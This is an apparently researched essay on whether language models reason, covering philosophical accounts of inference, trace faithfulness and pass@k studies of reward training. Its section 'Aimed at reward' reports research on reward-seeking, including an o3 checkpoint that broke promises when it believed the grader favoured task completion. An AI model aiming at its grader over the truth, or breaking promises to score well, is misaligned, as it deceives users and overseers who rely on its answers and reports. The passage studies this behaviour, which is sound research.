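Philosophers have long asked how inference differs from merely having one thought after another. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives a simple example of inference. You recall that it rained last night, and you know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, contrasts this with a gloomy man who thinks of all the suffering in the world whenever he thinks that he is having fun. The content of the first thought causes the second, but he hasn't inferred anything.

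Boghossian explains the difference with his Taking Condition. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. The gloomy man doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering. If Kambhampati is right, language models resemble the gloomy man, except that their associations are far richer and often lead to true conclusions.

A well-known objection goes back to Lewis Carroll in 1895. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, start with someone who thinks that her keys are in her bag or her jacket, that they aren't in her jacket, and so that they are in her bag. The trouble comes in three steps:

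1. Suppose that taking is a belief, in this case the belief that the two premises support the conclusion.
2. If this belief helps her reach the conclusion by acting as another premise, she now has three premises.
3. The condition then applies again, so she must also believe that the three premises support the conclusion. This makes a fourth premise, and so on without end.

She never reaches a conclusion about the bag. If the taking is instead part of how she uses a rule, she would seem to need a further inference to see that the rule covers her keys. McHugh and Way also object that small children and animals appear to reason without a concept of support. Wright (2012) concluded from the regress that philosophers should drop the condition, and Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

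Boghossian answers that people see by intuition, without a prior inference, that simple premises support a conclusion. Taking the premises to support the conclusion can then guide them without extra reasoning each time, just as a tennis player's standing intention to use a backhand for balls on the left guides her strokes. In quick, everyday inference, people do this tacitly. He thinks children probably grasp the idea of one thing following from another by age three or four, and he accepts that animals don't infer in his sense.

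This defence makes the condition hard to use against language models. If people can take premises to support a conclusion without noticing that they do, a critic can't rule out that a model does the same just because there is no visible sign of it. Boghossian instead excludes machines because people hold only their designers, builders or users responsible for the machines' reasoning. But a model's answer could depend on the premises in the right way even if nobody would blame the model for a mistake.

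In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) compare the condition with two less demanding accounts of inference. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a basic inference needs only a built-in rule that responds to the form of a thought, whatever the thought is about. According to Buckner, inference is a refined kind of association. His example is a group of lions that have learned that a giraffe, normally too dangerous to hunt, is safe to attack when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. If Buckner is right, a model that works by association could still be reasoning.

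Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models think at all, they only associate. They hold that associations, unlike inferences, can be changed only by certain non-rational interventions, and that this is true of a model's transitions from one thought to the next. The claim about models seems doubtful, because a model that has attributed a wet lawn to rain will usually change its answer when told that the sprinkler ran all night, with no change to its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues would have to describe this as one association displacing another, and the same description might then fit a good deal of human reasoning.

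*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies a related requirement, that a belief must rest on the reasons for it. A student who ignores the teacher's explanation and happens to give the correct answer doesn't know it. The paper argues that language models fail this requirement because they sometimes do the right thing but explain it wrongly, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but can't fix it. A faulty explanation is good evidence that the answer didn't rest on that explanation, but the answer may still have rested on something sound that the model never wrote down.

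### McDermott's warning about names

Some of the confusion comes from the words researchers use. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they assume what the researcher has yet to show, and may mislead the researcher most of all. In a passage reprinted by Quanta Magazine, he advised researchers to call the main loop of such a program "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

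The advice works well on reasoning models. DeepSeek reported that its model learned to use more thinking time. If we replace "thinking" with "G0034", the model wrote more G0034 as training went on and its accuracy rose. That description is just as true, but nobody would take it as proof of thought.

But "retrieval" and "mumbling" are also labels. "Retrieval" suggests that the answer, or most of it, was already stored. Kambhampati has to show that it was, just as his opponents have to show that the trace is thinking.

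### What would refute the view

One way to test this view is to disguise the names in a problem. This should lower the score of a system that matches familiar wording, but not of one that follows the logic. People also find logic puzzles harder in unfamiliar terms, though, so a small drop would be weak evidence. The collapse in GPT-4's performance that Kambhampati's group saw is stronger evidence that the model was matching familiar wording.

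Kambhampati also expects models to fail on problems that need more steps than their training prepared them for, a limit he calls the inference horizon. But someone who follows a correct method and gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Either view would therefore predict a gradual decline, and only a sharp drop near the lengths seen in training would favour retrieval. Newer models can handle more steps before they fail, which Kambhampati attributes to more examples and cleverer rewards.

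Millière and Buckner give a testable version of the sceptical claim, that models interpolate, succeeding on problems similar enough to their training examples, but mostly fail to extrapolate beyond them. Testing this requires knowing what was in the training data. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained models only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between them. This shows that a language model can learn a grammatical rule that applies beyond its training examples. A similar result for multi-step problems would be stronger evidence against the retrieval view than a famous proof from a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what that model was trained on.

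Evidence from inside a model could be even more direct. Suppose researchers found a model carrying digits in addition, changed a carried digit in its activations, and saw the answer change exactly as the method requires, for numbers of any length they tried. It would then be wrong to call that model's addition retrieval, though the same model might still plan a journey by retrieval. Kambhampati says only that models "probably" aren't learning the algorithm "most of the time", so one such case wouldn't refute him, but many would.

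The view could also become untestable. Mathematicians build new proofs from known techniques, so if a new proof counts as retrieval whenever its parts resemble something in the training data, no result could count against the view. To avoid this, its defenders would have to say in advance how far a problem must be from the training data before retrieval should fail. The inference horizon is a start, but it measures distance only in steps, and a problem that takes few steps can also be unlike anything in the training data.

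## Views in between: reasoning learned earlier, hidden inside, or aimed at reward

Bubeck and Kambhampati agree that OpenAI's model solved a hard problem but disagree about whether it did so by reasoning. Other researchers doubt that these are the only two positions. Some think that models learned to reason before any reward training, from text that people wrote. Others think that models reason in their activations and use the written reasoning trace as working memory. Still others, mostly people who work on AI safety, worry that models reason about what will earn reward, which isn't always what is true.

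### Learned earlier

A base model's training text contains many worked solutions in which people set subgoals, check results and abandon bad approaches. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that the base model learns these moves, and that reward training mostly teaches it when to make them. Suppose a base model can check a sum when asked, but rarely does so unprompted. During reward training, attempts that happen to include a check after an error-prone step will earn more reward, so the model checks more often at such points and its accuracy rises, even though it already knew how to check.

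They argue that reward training works on the model's own attempts, so it favours what the model can already do. Distillation, which trains a model to copy another model's traces, can introduce moves that the copying model never had. In their experiments, triggering the right kind of move inside the base model at the right moment recovered about 76% of the accuracy gain from reward training, but only 11% of the gain from distillation. They caution that the low distillation figure may partly reflect the limits of their method.

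Learning only from its own attempts limits a model less than it seems to. Each update can only strengthen something the model tried, but after thousands of updates it tries different things. A combination of reasoning steps that the base model would almost never produce could therefore become common in stages.

Knowing when to use a move can also be most of a skill, as in chess, where even a beginner knows how every piece moves. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search for a chain of ideas that connects a question to an answer, in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. By that definition, a model that learns from rewards when to check, backtrack and stop has learned a large part of reasoning, even if it could already perform each step before that training.

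Kambhampati could accept most of this and still deny that the base model reasons. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that human-sounding traces may imitate "cultural routines" in the training text. Writing "let me check" would then be like copying a gesture from a ritual. The two accounts differ over what happens next, because a real check changes what the model does when it finds a mistake.

### Hidden inside

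Mitchell's summary for Quanta Magazine was that the training works although the trace may be unfaithful and partly unnecessary. This is less puzzling if the trace was never meant as a report. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the mental work behind them. A visitor who read the board could easily misunderstand it.

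A model is in much the same position, since it can build on earlier work only if it can recover that work from the text. In computing, the information a process needs in order to continue is called its state, and Levy and colleagues think a trace is state in this sense.

They illustrate the difference between a state and an explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, a program multiplies the earlier ones in pairs, working inwards from both ends, and adds the results:

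42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

The program needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but you can't tell from them how it did so, because the sequence doesn't include any of the multiplication. A different program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42. Another could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. Its trace would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which is wrong if read as Catalan numbers, but the program would still get the right answer.

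These examples show that a trace can be causally important without being readable, but they don't show that language models' traces are like this. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human language may make models more likely to use words with their ordinary meanings, since a private code would take extra computation. Mitchell's point that much of the text can be removed also counts slightly against their view. If the trace is the model's only memory between steps, cutting much of it should do harm. Presumably a lot of the text is padding, or repeats information that the model can recover from the rest.

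Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, gives the activations a larger role, arguing that a model's intermediate conclusions form a path through them and that the written steps show only part of that path. Wang compares this hypothesis with two rivals. One is that the written steps do the reasoning, and the other is that models benefit from more computation, whatever form it takes.

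The arithmetic example shows how a researcher might tell the three explanations apart. A model asked for 15% of 80 writes "10% is 8, and half of that is 4", and the researcher changes the 4 to a 5 before the model answers. If the written steps do the reasoning, the answer should change from 12 to 13. If the activations already determined the answer, it should stay at 12 until the researcher changes the activations. If only the amount of computation matters, a row of dots in place of the words should help just as much. Most experiments can't separate the explanations this cleanly, because asking for a trace changes the text, the activations and the amount of computation at once.

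Wang concludes that activations should be the default place to look for reasoning, partly because they sometimes indicate an answer before the text does. Wang makes an exception for tasks where the answer must come from the written steps, such as when another program runs them, and for tasks that mainly reward a longer search. Better-controlled experiments could also overturn this default.

A model can do only so much computation before each token, so long reasoning has to pass through the text at some point. Researchers disagree about whether people can read it there. Nwadike and colleagues think the trace is the best place to evaluate reasoning, while Levy and colleagues think researchers must first work out how the model uses the trace.

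### Aimed at reward

A model could reason well but towards the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that learned to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays partly by recognizing which hospital had taken them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, worry that a language model may learn to track its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

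Suppose the answer key for "what is 15% of 80?" mistakenly lists 13. A model that aims at the truth writes 12 and gets no reward, while a reward-seeking model writes 13 if it can tell what the key lists. When the key is correct, both models write 12 and get the same reward, so training on questions with correct keys doesn't favor either model, no matter how many questions are added.

This view differs from Kambhampati's because working out what a grader will reward takes reasoning. A model that aims only at reward may reason very well, as may a lawyer who argues for whoever is paying. The problem arises when the grader is flawed or absent, because the answer the model aims for can then differ from the true one. To test for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run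 without safety training, broke a promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on only some kinds of task.

Not every model trained with rewards has to be like this. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these needn't be about reward. If a program earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. Reward can strengthen a thought such as "this will score well" only if the model has that thought in the first place.

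Turner left open how starting from a language model changes this. It could matter a great deal, because text about graders and test cases is common on the web. A language model may well produce thoughts about its score early in training, and reward can then strengthen them. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during training on some tasks, as one would expect if reward were strengthening such thoughts.

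### Does it matter where the ability came from?

If correction can produce real reasoning in people, then training a model by rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself show that its reasoning is fake, though the wording of the question may suggest it does. An accountant can really add even if she learned from marked exercises or, as Kempt and Lavie would say, by imitating others.

Teachers do more than mark answers. They also explain, look at the working and notice when a pupil has the right answer for a bad reason. This difference affects how likely training is to produce reasoning, but not whether reasoning produced by rewarding correct answers would count.

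The better reply to the argument from human learning is to accept all this and ask what the rewards reinforced. A pupil with only an answer key might learn the method, memorize the key, or notice that the answers in one chapter are always even. If all three give the right answers, the marks don't show which one the pupil learned. Turner's point about the red object is a reason not to assume either that a model trained with rewards aims only at reward or that a model rewarded for correct answers must have learned a sound method.

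What we should expect to find in a model therefore depends on what it saw in training. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain kind and another that has seen 10,000. The first may need to reason to solve the next question, while the second may need only something like "muscle memory". Mitchell's newsletter post *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, written before reasoning models appeared, reports that on one set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten published before its training data ended and none of ten published afterwards.

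A run of correct answers should change those expectations more when a shortcut would often get the questions wrong. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to use a sound method or a shortcut. The sound method gets 99% of questions right and the shortcut gets 90%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the sound method by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1, so after 50 correct answers the odds are about 117 to 1. If the shortcut also gets 99% right, the odds stay even, however many questions the model answers correctly. Varied training problems help because they are more likely to include some where the shortcut fails, and only on those do rewards favour the sound method.

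There is even less reason to expect the trace to be faithful, since an outcome reward scores only the final answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning might encourage faithful traces, but "the chances are not very high".

So the origin of a model's abilities can't settle whether it really reasons, but it does show where to look for evidence, in problems and interventions for which the competing views predict different results. Few of the researchers have taken a position on every point below, so some of the predictions are what their views most naturally imply.

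| View | New abilities from reward training | Valid steps | Causal role of the trace | Faithfulness | Transfer to new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models reason because they solve problems that need it | Yes, as models learn to build on and correct their own work | Mostly valid, since one error can spoil the rest | Large: changing a step often changes the answer | Often faithful, but reasoning doesn't require it | Good, with some odd failures |
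| Models retrieve and imitate | Better guesses, but rarely a general method | Often invalid, even before correct answers | The text helps, but its meaning matters little | Only by accident | Poor far from the training examples |
| Models learned to reason earlier | Few: mainly better timing of existing moves | About as sound as the base model's steps, with more checking | Checks and changes of approach help when well timed | Partial: the kind of move is real, but details may be missing | As far as the base model's moves reach |
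| Models reason in their activations | Possible, but visible only inside the model | No guarantee, since the text may be shorthand | It stores results, but changing activations may matter more | Incomplete at best | Depends on the internal method, not on how the trace reads |
| Models reason towards reward | Yes, including skill at predicting the grader | Valid where sound steps are the surest way to score | Varies: beliefs about the grader can act without appearing in it | Unreliable about why the model chose an answer | Good under a sound checker, unreliable under a flawed one or none |

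## Does reward training extend what a model can solve?

Reward training greatly raised R1-Zero's single-attempt score on AIME 2024. The model may have learned to solve problems that its base model couldn't, or it may now reliably solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Either change would raise a single-attempt score, so researchers tell them apart by giving both models many attempts at each problem.

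### Counting many attempts

Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For that problem,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers sample n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

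pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 8 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, there are 70 possible sets, and 15 of them contain only wrong attempts. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it can solve in many. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After training, it has a 50% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but it can never solve more than 60% of the problems, while the base model would solve nearly all of them given enough attempts.

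| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 56.3% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is 15 times as accurate as the base model. With 46 or more attempts, the base model solves more problems, because training has left the trained model unable to solve 40% of them.

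### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other groups had trained with rewards. They used six sets of mathematics questions, from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, and sampled up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per question. With one attempt, the trained models scored higher, in one case by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every set. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the largest base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

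The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. Of the 30 AIME questions, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

In the researchers' own training run, single-attempt accuracy on held-out competition questions rose from 10.2% to 25.1% in the first 150 steps, but only to 28.3% by step 450. Over the same two periods, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and avoided most of the drop in pass@256. One likely cause of the drop is that a trained model's attempts are more alike. But when the researchers increased the randomness of the trained model's sampling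 until its output was as varied as the base model's, it improved only slightly and still fell behind the base model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that current methods don't take a model beyond its base. They leave open whether longer training or better exploration could. Distillation did raise the whole curve, including at large k, so their test can detect an expansion in what a model can solve.

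They also report that base models assign high probability to the trained models' traces, as measured by perplexity, which reflects the average probability of each token. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two AIME problems, and because an average over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a single token that the base model would pick one time in 1,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

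### Right answers from wrong steps

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, without doing any mathematics. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed the questions that a model could guess, which left 18 of the 30, and got similar curves. They also read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one valid trace for five of the six questions they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

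*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that lucky answers explain much of the base models' recovery. On an AIME question about rhombuses with their corners on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, put its centre in the wrong place, and still got the correct answer, 480. The researchers' measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k, except that c counts only attempts in which both the answer and the trace are correct.

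They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another group had trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 questions, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The trained model had little or no advantage on the other three sets of questions. On two of them, the base model could already produce correct solutions given enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model did no better, perhaps because its training had included only mathematics with whole-number answers.

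There were too many traces for people to read, so a language model with 8 billion parameters graded each one three times. The researchers call this a key limitation. At large k, a grader's mistakes matter as much as lucky guesses do. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer in 50 of 1,024 attempts, always through bad steps, and the grader wrongly accepts 10% of bad traces. The chance that it accepts at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. Requiring all three gradings to accept a trace lowers this to about 5% if the mistakes are independent, but the grader may well repeat its mistake when it rereads the same trace.

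Wrong rejections bias the comparison in the other direction, against the base model. A base model may have only one or two valid traces for a hard question, so a single wrong rejection can make the question look unsolved, whereas a trained model with hundreds of valid traces would hardly be affected. Wen and colleagues checked many of the rejected traces by hand and agreed with the grader about the critical errors. They also acknowledge that the trained model may simply have learned to write traces in which this grader can't find a mistake.

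Programming avoids most of this difficulty, because code that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, Wen and colleagues found that a reward-trained model with 7 billion parameters kept its lead over its starting model up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had seen other reward-trained models lose their lead on the same benchmark, so the result seems to depend on how a model is trained. Wen and colleagues' starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. When they applied reward training to the same starting model in mathematics, it gave no lasting lead, even by CoT-Pass@K.

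### Small gains along a chain

Training can bring a problem within a model's reach by making the model more reliable at steps it can already do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue this with arithmetic in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 16.8%. Making each step a little over twice as reliable therefore makes the whole solution about 69 times as likely.

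To test this, the researchers invented four systems of algebra that would not have appeared in the models' earlier training. In one, each item is three letters, and combining two items adds them position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. So ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. They trained models of up to 12 billion parameters, rewarding them only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

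Of the problems that the models failed in all 128 attempts before reward training, 22.6% were solved in at least one attempt in eight afterward, and the average success rate on these was about 60%. The product of the accuracies on individual steps also predicted accuracy on whole chains, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Accuracy on some single operations fell, mainly in the Llama and Gemma models, which is another way training can raise the average while models stop solving some problems they could solve before.

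Wang and colleagues treat the newly solvable problems as new capabilities, but a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by a standard statistical rule that divides 3 by the number of attempts. In their own example, a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. It would probably look incapable at 128 attempts but capable at 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues used on AIME. The multiplication argument therefore explains how reward training could make a large practical difference even if the base model caught up with enough attempts.

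### Combining skills

The argument also assumes that the model attempts the right steps in the right order. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reward training can teach this. They gave 25 short text-changing functions meaningless names and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict what each one does. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another puts each character in its own quotation marks, so "ab" becomes «a»«b». Applying them in that order to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

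The researchers then hid the definitions and trained the model on pairs of functions, rewarding only correct answers. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in those pairs. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, though the model had never been trained on chains that long. When the model was instead trained to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs, its accuracy on chains of three never exceeded 2.6%.

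Extra attempts did not close the gap between the trained model and its starting model on the longer chains. With five functions, the trained model led by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 at 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the gap shrank, as it had for Yue and colleagues, because the starting model could often solve these with enough attempts. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can therefore hide a gain on the hard ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests found little new ability because they used problems on which base models already did well.

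When the researchers applied reward training to single functions only, accuracy on those reached about 90%. If chaining were just a matter of getting each step right, chains of three should have succeeded about 0.9³ of the time, or 73%. Accuracy was close to zero. In most of its failures, the model ignored that there was a chain at all, and in most of the others it misread the structure. A better formula therefore has another factor:

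P(solving the chain) ≈ P(choosing the right plan) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the chances of getting each step right. This may explain why practice on single steps was enough for Wang and colleagues but not for Yuan and colleagues. A string of algebraic operations looks familiar, so those models probably already knew to work through it in order, and only the steps held them back. With the nested functions, the plan was missing too.

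Other experiments support the idea that the plan needs its own training. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at two separate mathematical skills through reward training but mostly failed when a problem needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reward training extended a model's two-part solutions to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier training on worked solutions had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model gained nothing, even though it had each separate skill. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' starting model sometimes solved pairs without help, and reward training needs at least an occasional success to reinforce.

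Practising combinations also helps in more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which solving one requires the answer to the other. On unseen problems with three parts, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78.4% accuracy, compared with 58.5% after ordinary reward training. Because these are averages, they show better performance but not that the base model could never have solved the problems.

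*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives stronger evidence that combinations can be new. The researchers built an artificial task of rewriting strings by rules, so they knew exactly what the base model had been trained on. After reward training, the model could reliably solve, within 16 attempts, hard problems that the base model could almost never solve in 1,024.

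Models that learn to combine skills on one task can, within limits, do so on another. After Yuan and colleagues trained a model on text functions, its accuracy rose from about 17% to 35% on puzzles that involve making a target number from three given numbers, with no reward training on the puzzles. A model that had not first learned the puzzle's basic skills failed completely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on the puzzle itself and found that they could solve versions with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not practised. Some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

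### Longer runs and larger models

Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall over 450 steps, but some researchers suspect that such runs end too soon. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, extended training to thousands of steps. According to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a later model trained partly in this way, ProRL showed that performance can keep improving well past the point where others expected it to level off. Wen and colleagues report that ProRL's developers found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

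*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller study, found both effects in one model family. After training had apparently levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when formatting didn't count. The study also tested 29 grade-school problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token. When the researchers sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the base model, it solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so training had mostly made existing successes more reliable.

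More steps can't help with a problem the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by finding problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 such problems before applying rewards. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The gain can't be attributed to rewards alone, since the stronger model supplied the first successes, but it suggests that a model may need very few of them before reward training can extend what it solves.

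Tests on somewhat larger models also give conflicting results. *AuXSpec* (2026) tests a 27-billion-parameter model that writes precise, checkable descriptions of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, the reward-trained version solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. It also scored higher with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. However, the starting model had already been trained on examples of the task, so this is not a comparison with a raw base model. The gap was also still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256.

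*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion from many training recipes, including a newer version of ProRL and one for a 32-billion-parameter model. It finds that outcome rewards help models finish their answers and succeed more reliably, but rarely enable them to solve new problems. On its physics and mathematics problems, the net change in the share that models could solve was at most about two percentage points. Some apparent new successes disappeared when the base model had more attempts or more room to write. A base model that runs out of space before it answers can look incapable of solving a problem when it only needs more space.

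The contrast with *AuXSpec* fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation, because base models were trained on a great deal of worked physics and mathematics but probably few formal descriptions of programs. The largest models in these tests have only about a twentieth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3-Base. The same test can't be run on the strongest commercial models without their base models, which the companies keep private, so outsiders don't know how much of what those models can do was already possible before reward training.

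### Once in a thousand tries

Much of this evidence is compatible. Base models often have a small chance of solving standard mathematics problems, so reward training makes them more reliable, and a base model can match the trained one if it is given many attempts. When a model has the separate skills a problem needs but almost never combines them, rewarding the combination can teach it to solve problems that it would not otherwise solve in a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues are probably right that reward training did not extend what most of the models they tested could solve, but Yuan and colleagues are right that this is not a general limit of reward training.

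The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "can". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. Any model would therefore solve every problem with unlimited attempts, so saying that a solution was already among the base model's possible outputs is trivial. The claim needs to specify a number of attempts. For the same reason, no experiment can show that a problem was beyond a base model at any number of attempts, although *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes this from a 4-point lead at 64 attempts.

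One success in 1,000 attempts shows ability only if guessing would be unlikely to produce it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could find the correct one in 1,000 attempts without solving the problem. Random text would practically never contain a valid ten-step solution, so a model that writes one even once in 1,000 attempts must already have most of what the solution requires.

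It would still be odd to say that a base model can solve a problem if only one in 1,000 of its answers is right, just as we wouldn't say that a student with that record can do long division. In a long chain of reasoning, reliability at each step is a large part of the ability. Reliability also affects what a user can do with the model. If a program can check the answers, as it can for code with good tests or for formal proofs, the base model and the checker together can solve the problem in about 1,000 attempts. Without a checker, the user can't pick out the right answer from about 999 wrong ones. Reward training can therefore give a model an ability in the ordinary sense of the word without teaching it any step that its base model could not have written.

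## What reward training changes in a model's behaviour

Reward training changes how a model writes as well as how often it is right. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, and gave the original and trained versions 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model's answers were also twice as long, contained "Wait" about 5.7 times each instead of 0.3, and consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem". To test whether any of these habits caused the gain, the researchers introduced each one separately into the base model's text without changing its weights.

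### Borrowing one token in 25

In the main experiment, the two models write an answer together:

1. Both models read the question and the text so far, and each computes the probabilities of the next token.
2. The software compares the two models' most probable tokens.
3. If these are the same, the software samples the next token from the base model as usual. If they differ, it writes the trained model's most probable token.
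4. Both models receive the new token, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet accuracy reached 18.4%. Zhang and colleagues measure this as the share of the gain recovered:

recovery = (accuracy with borrowed tokens − base accuracy) ÷ (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

Recovery was 90.5%, with an error range of 77% to 109%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it was between 87% and 107% for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

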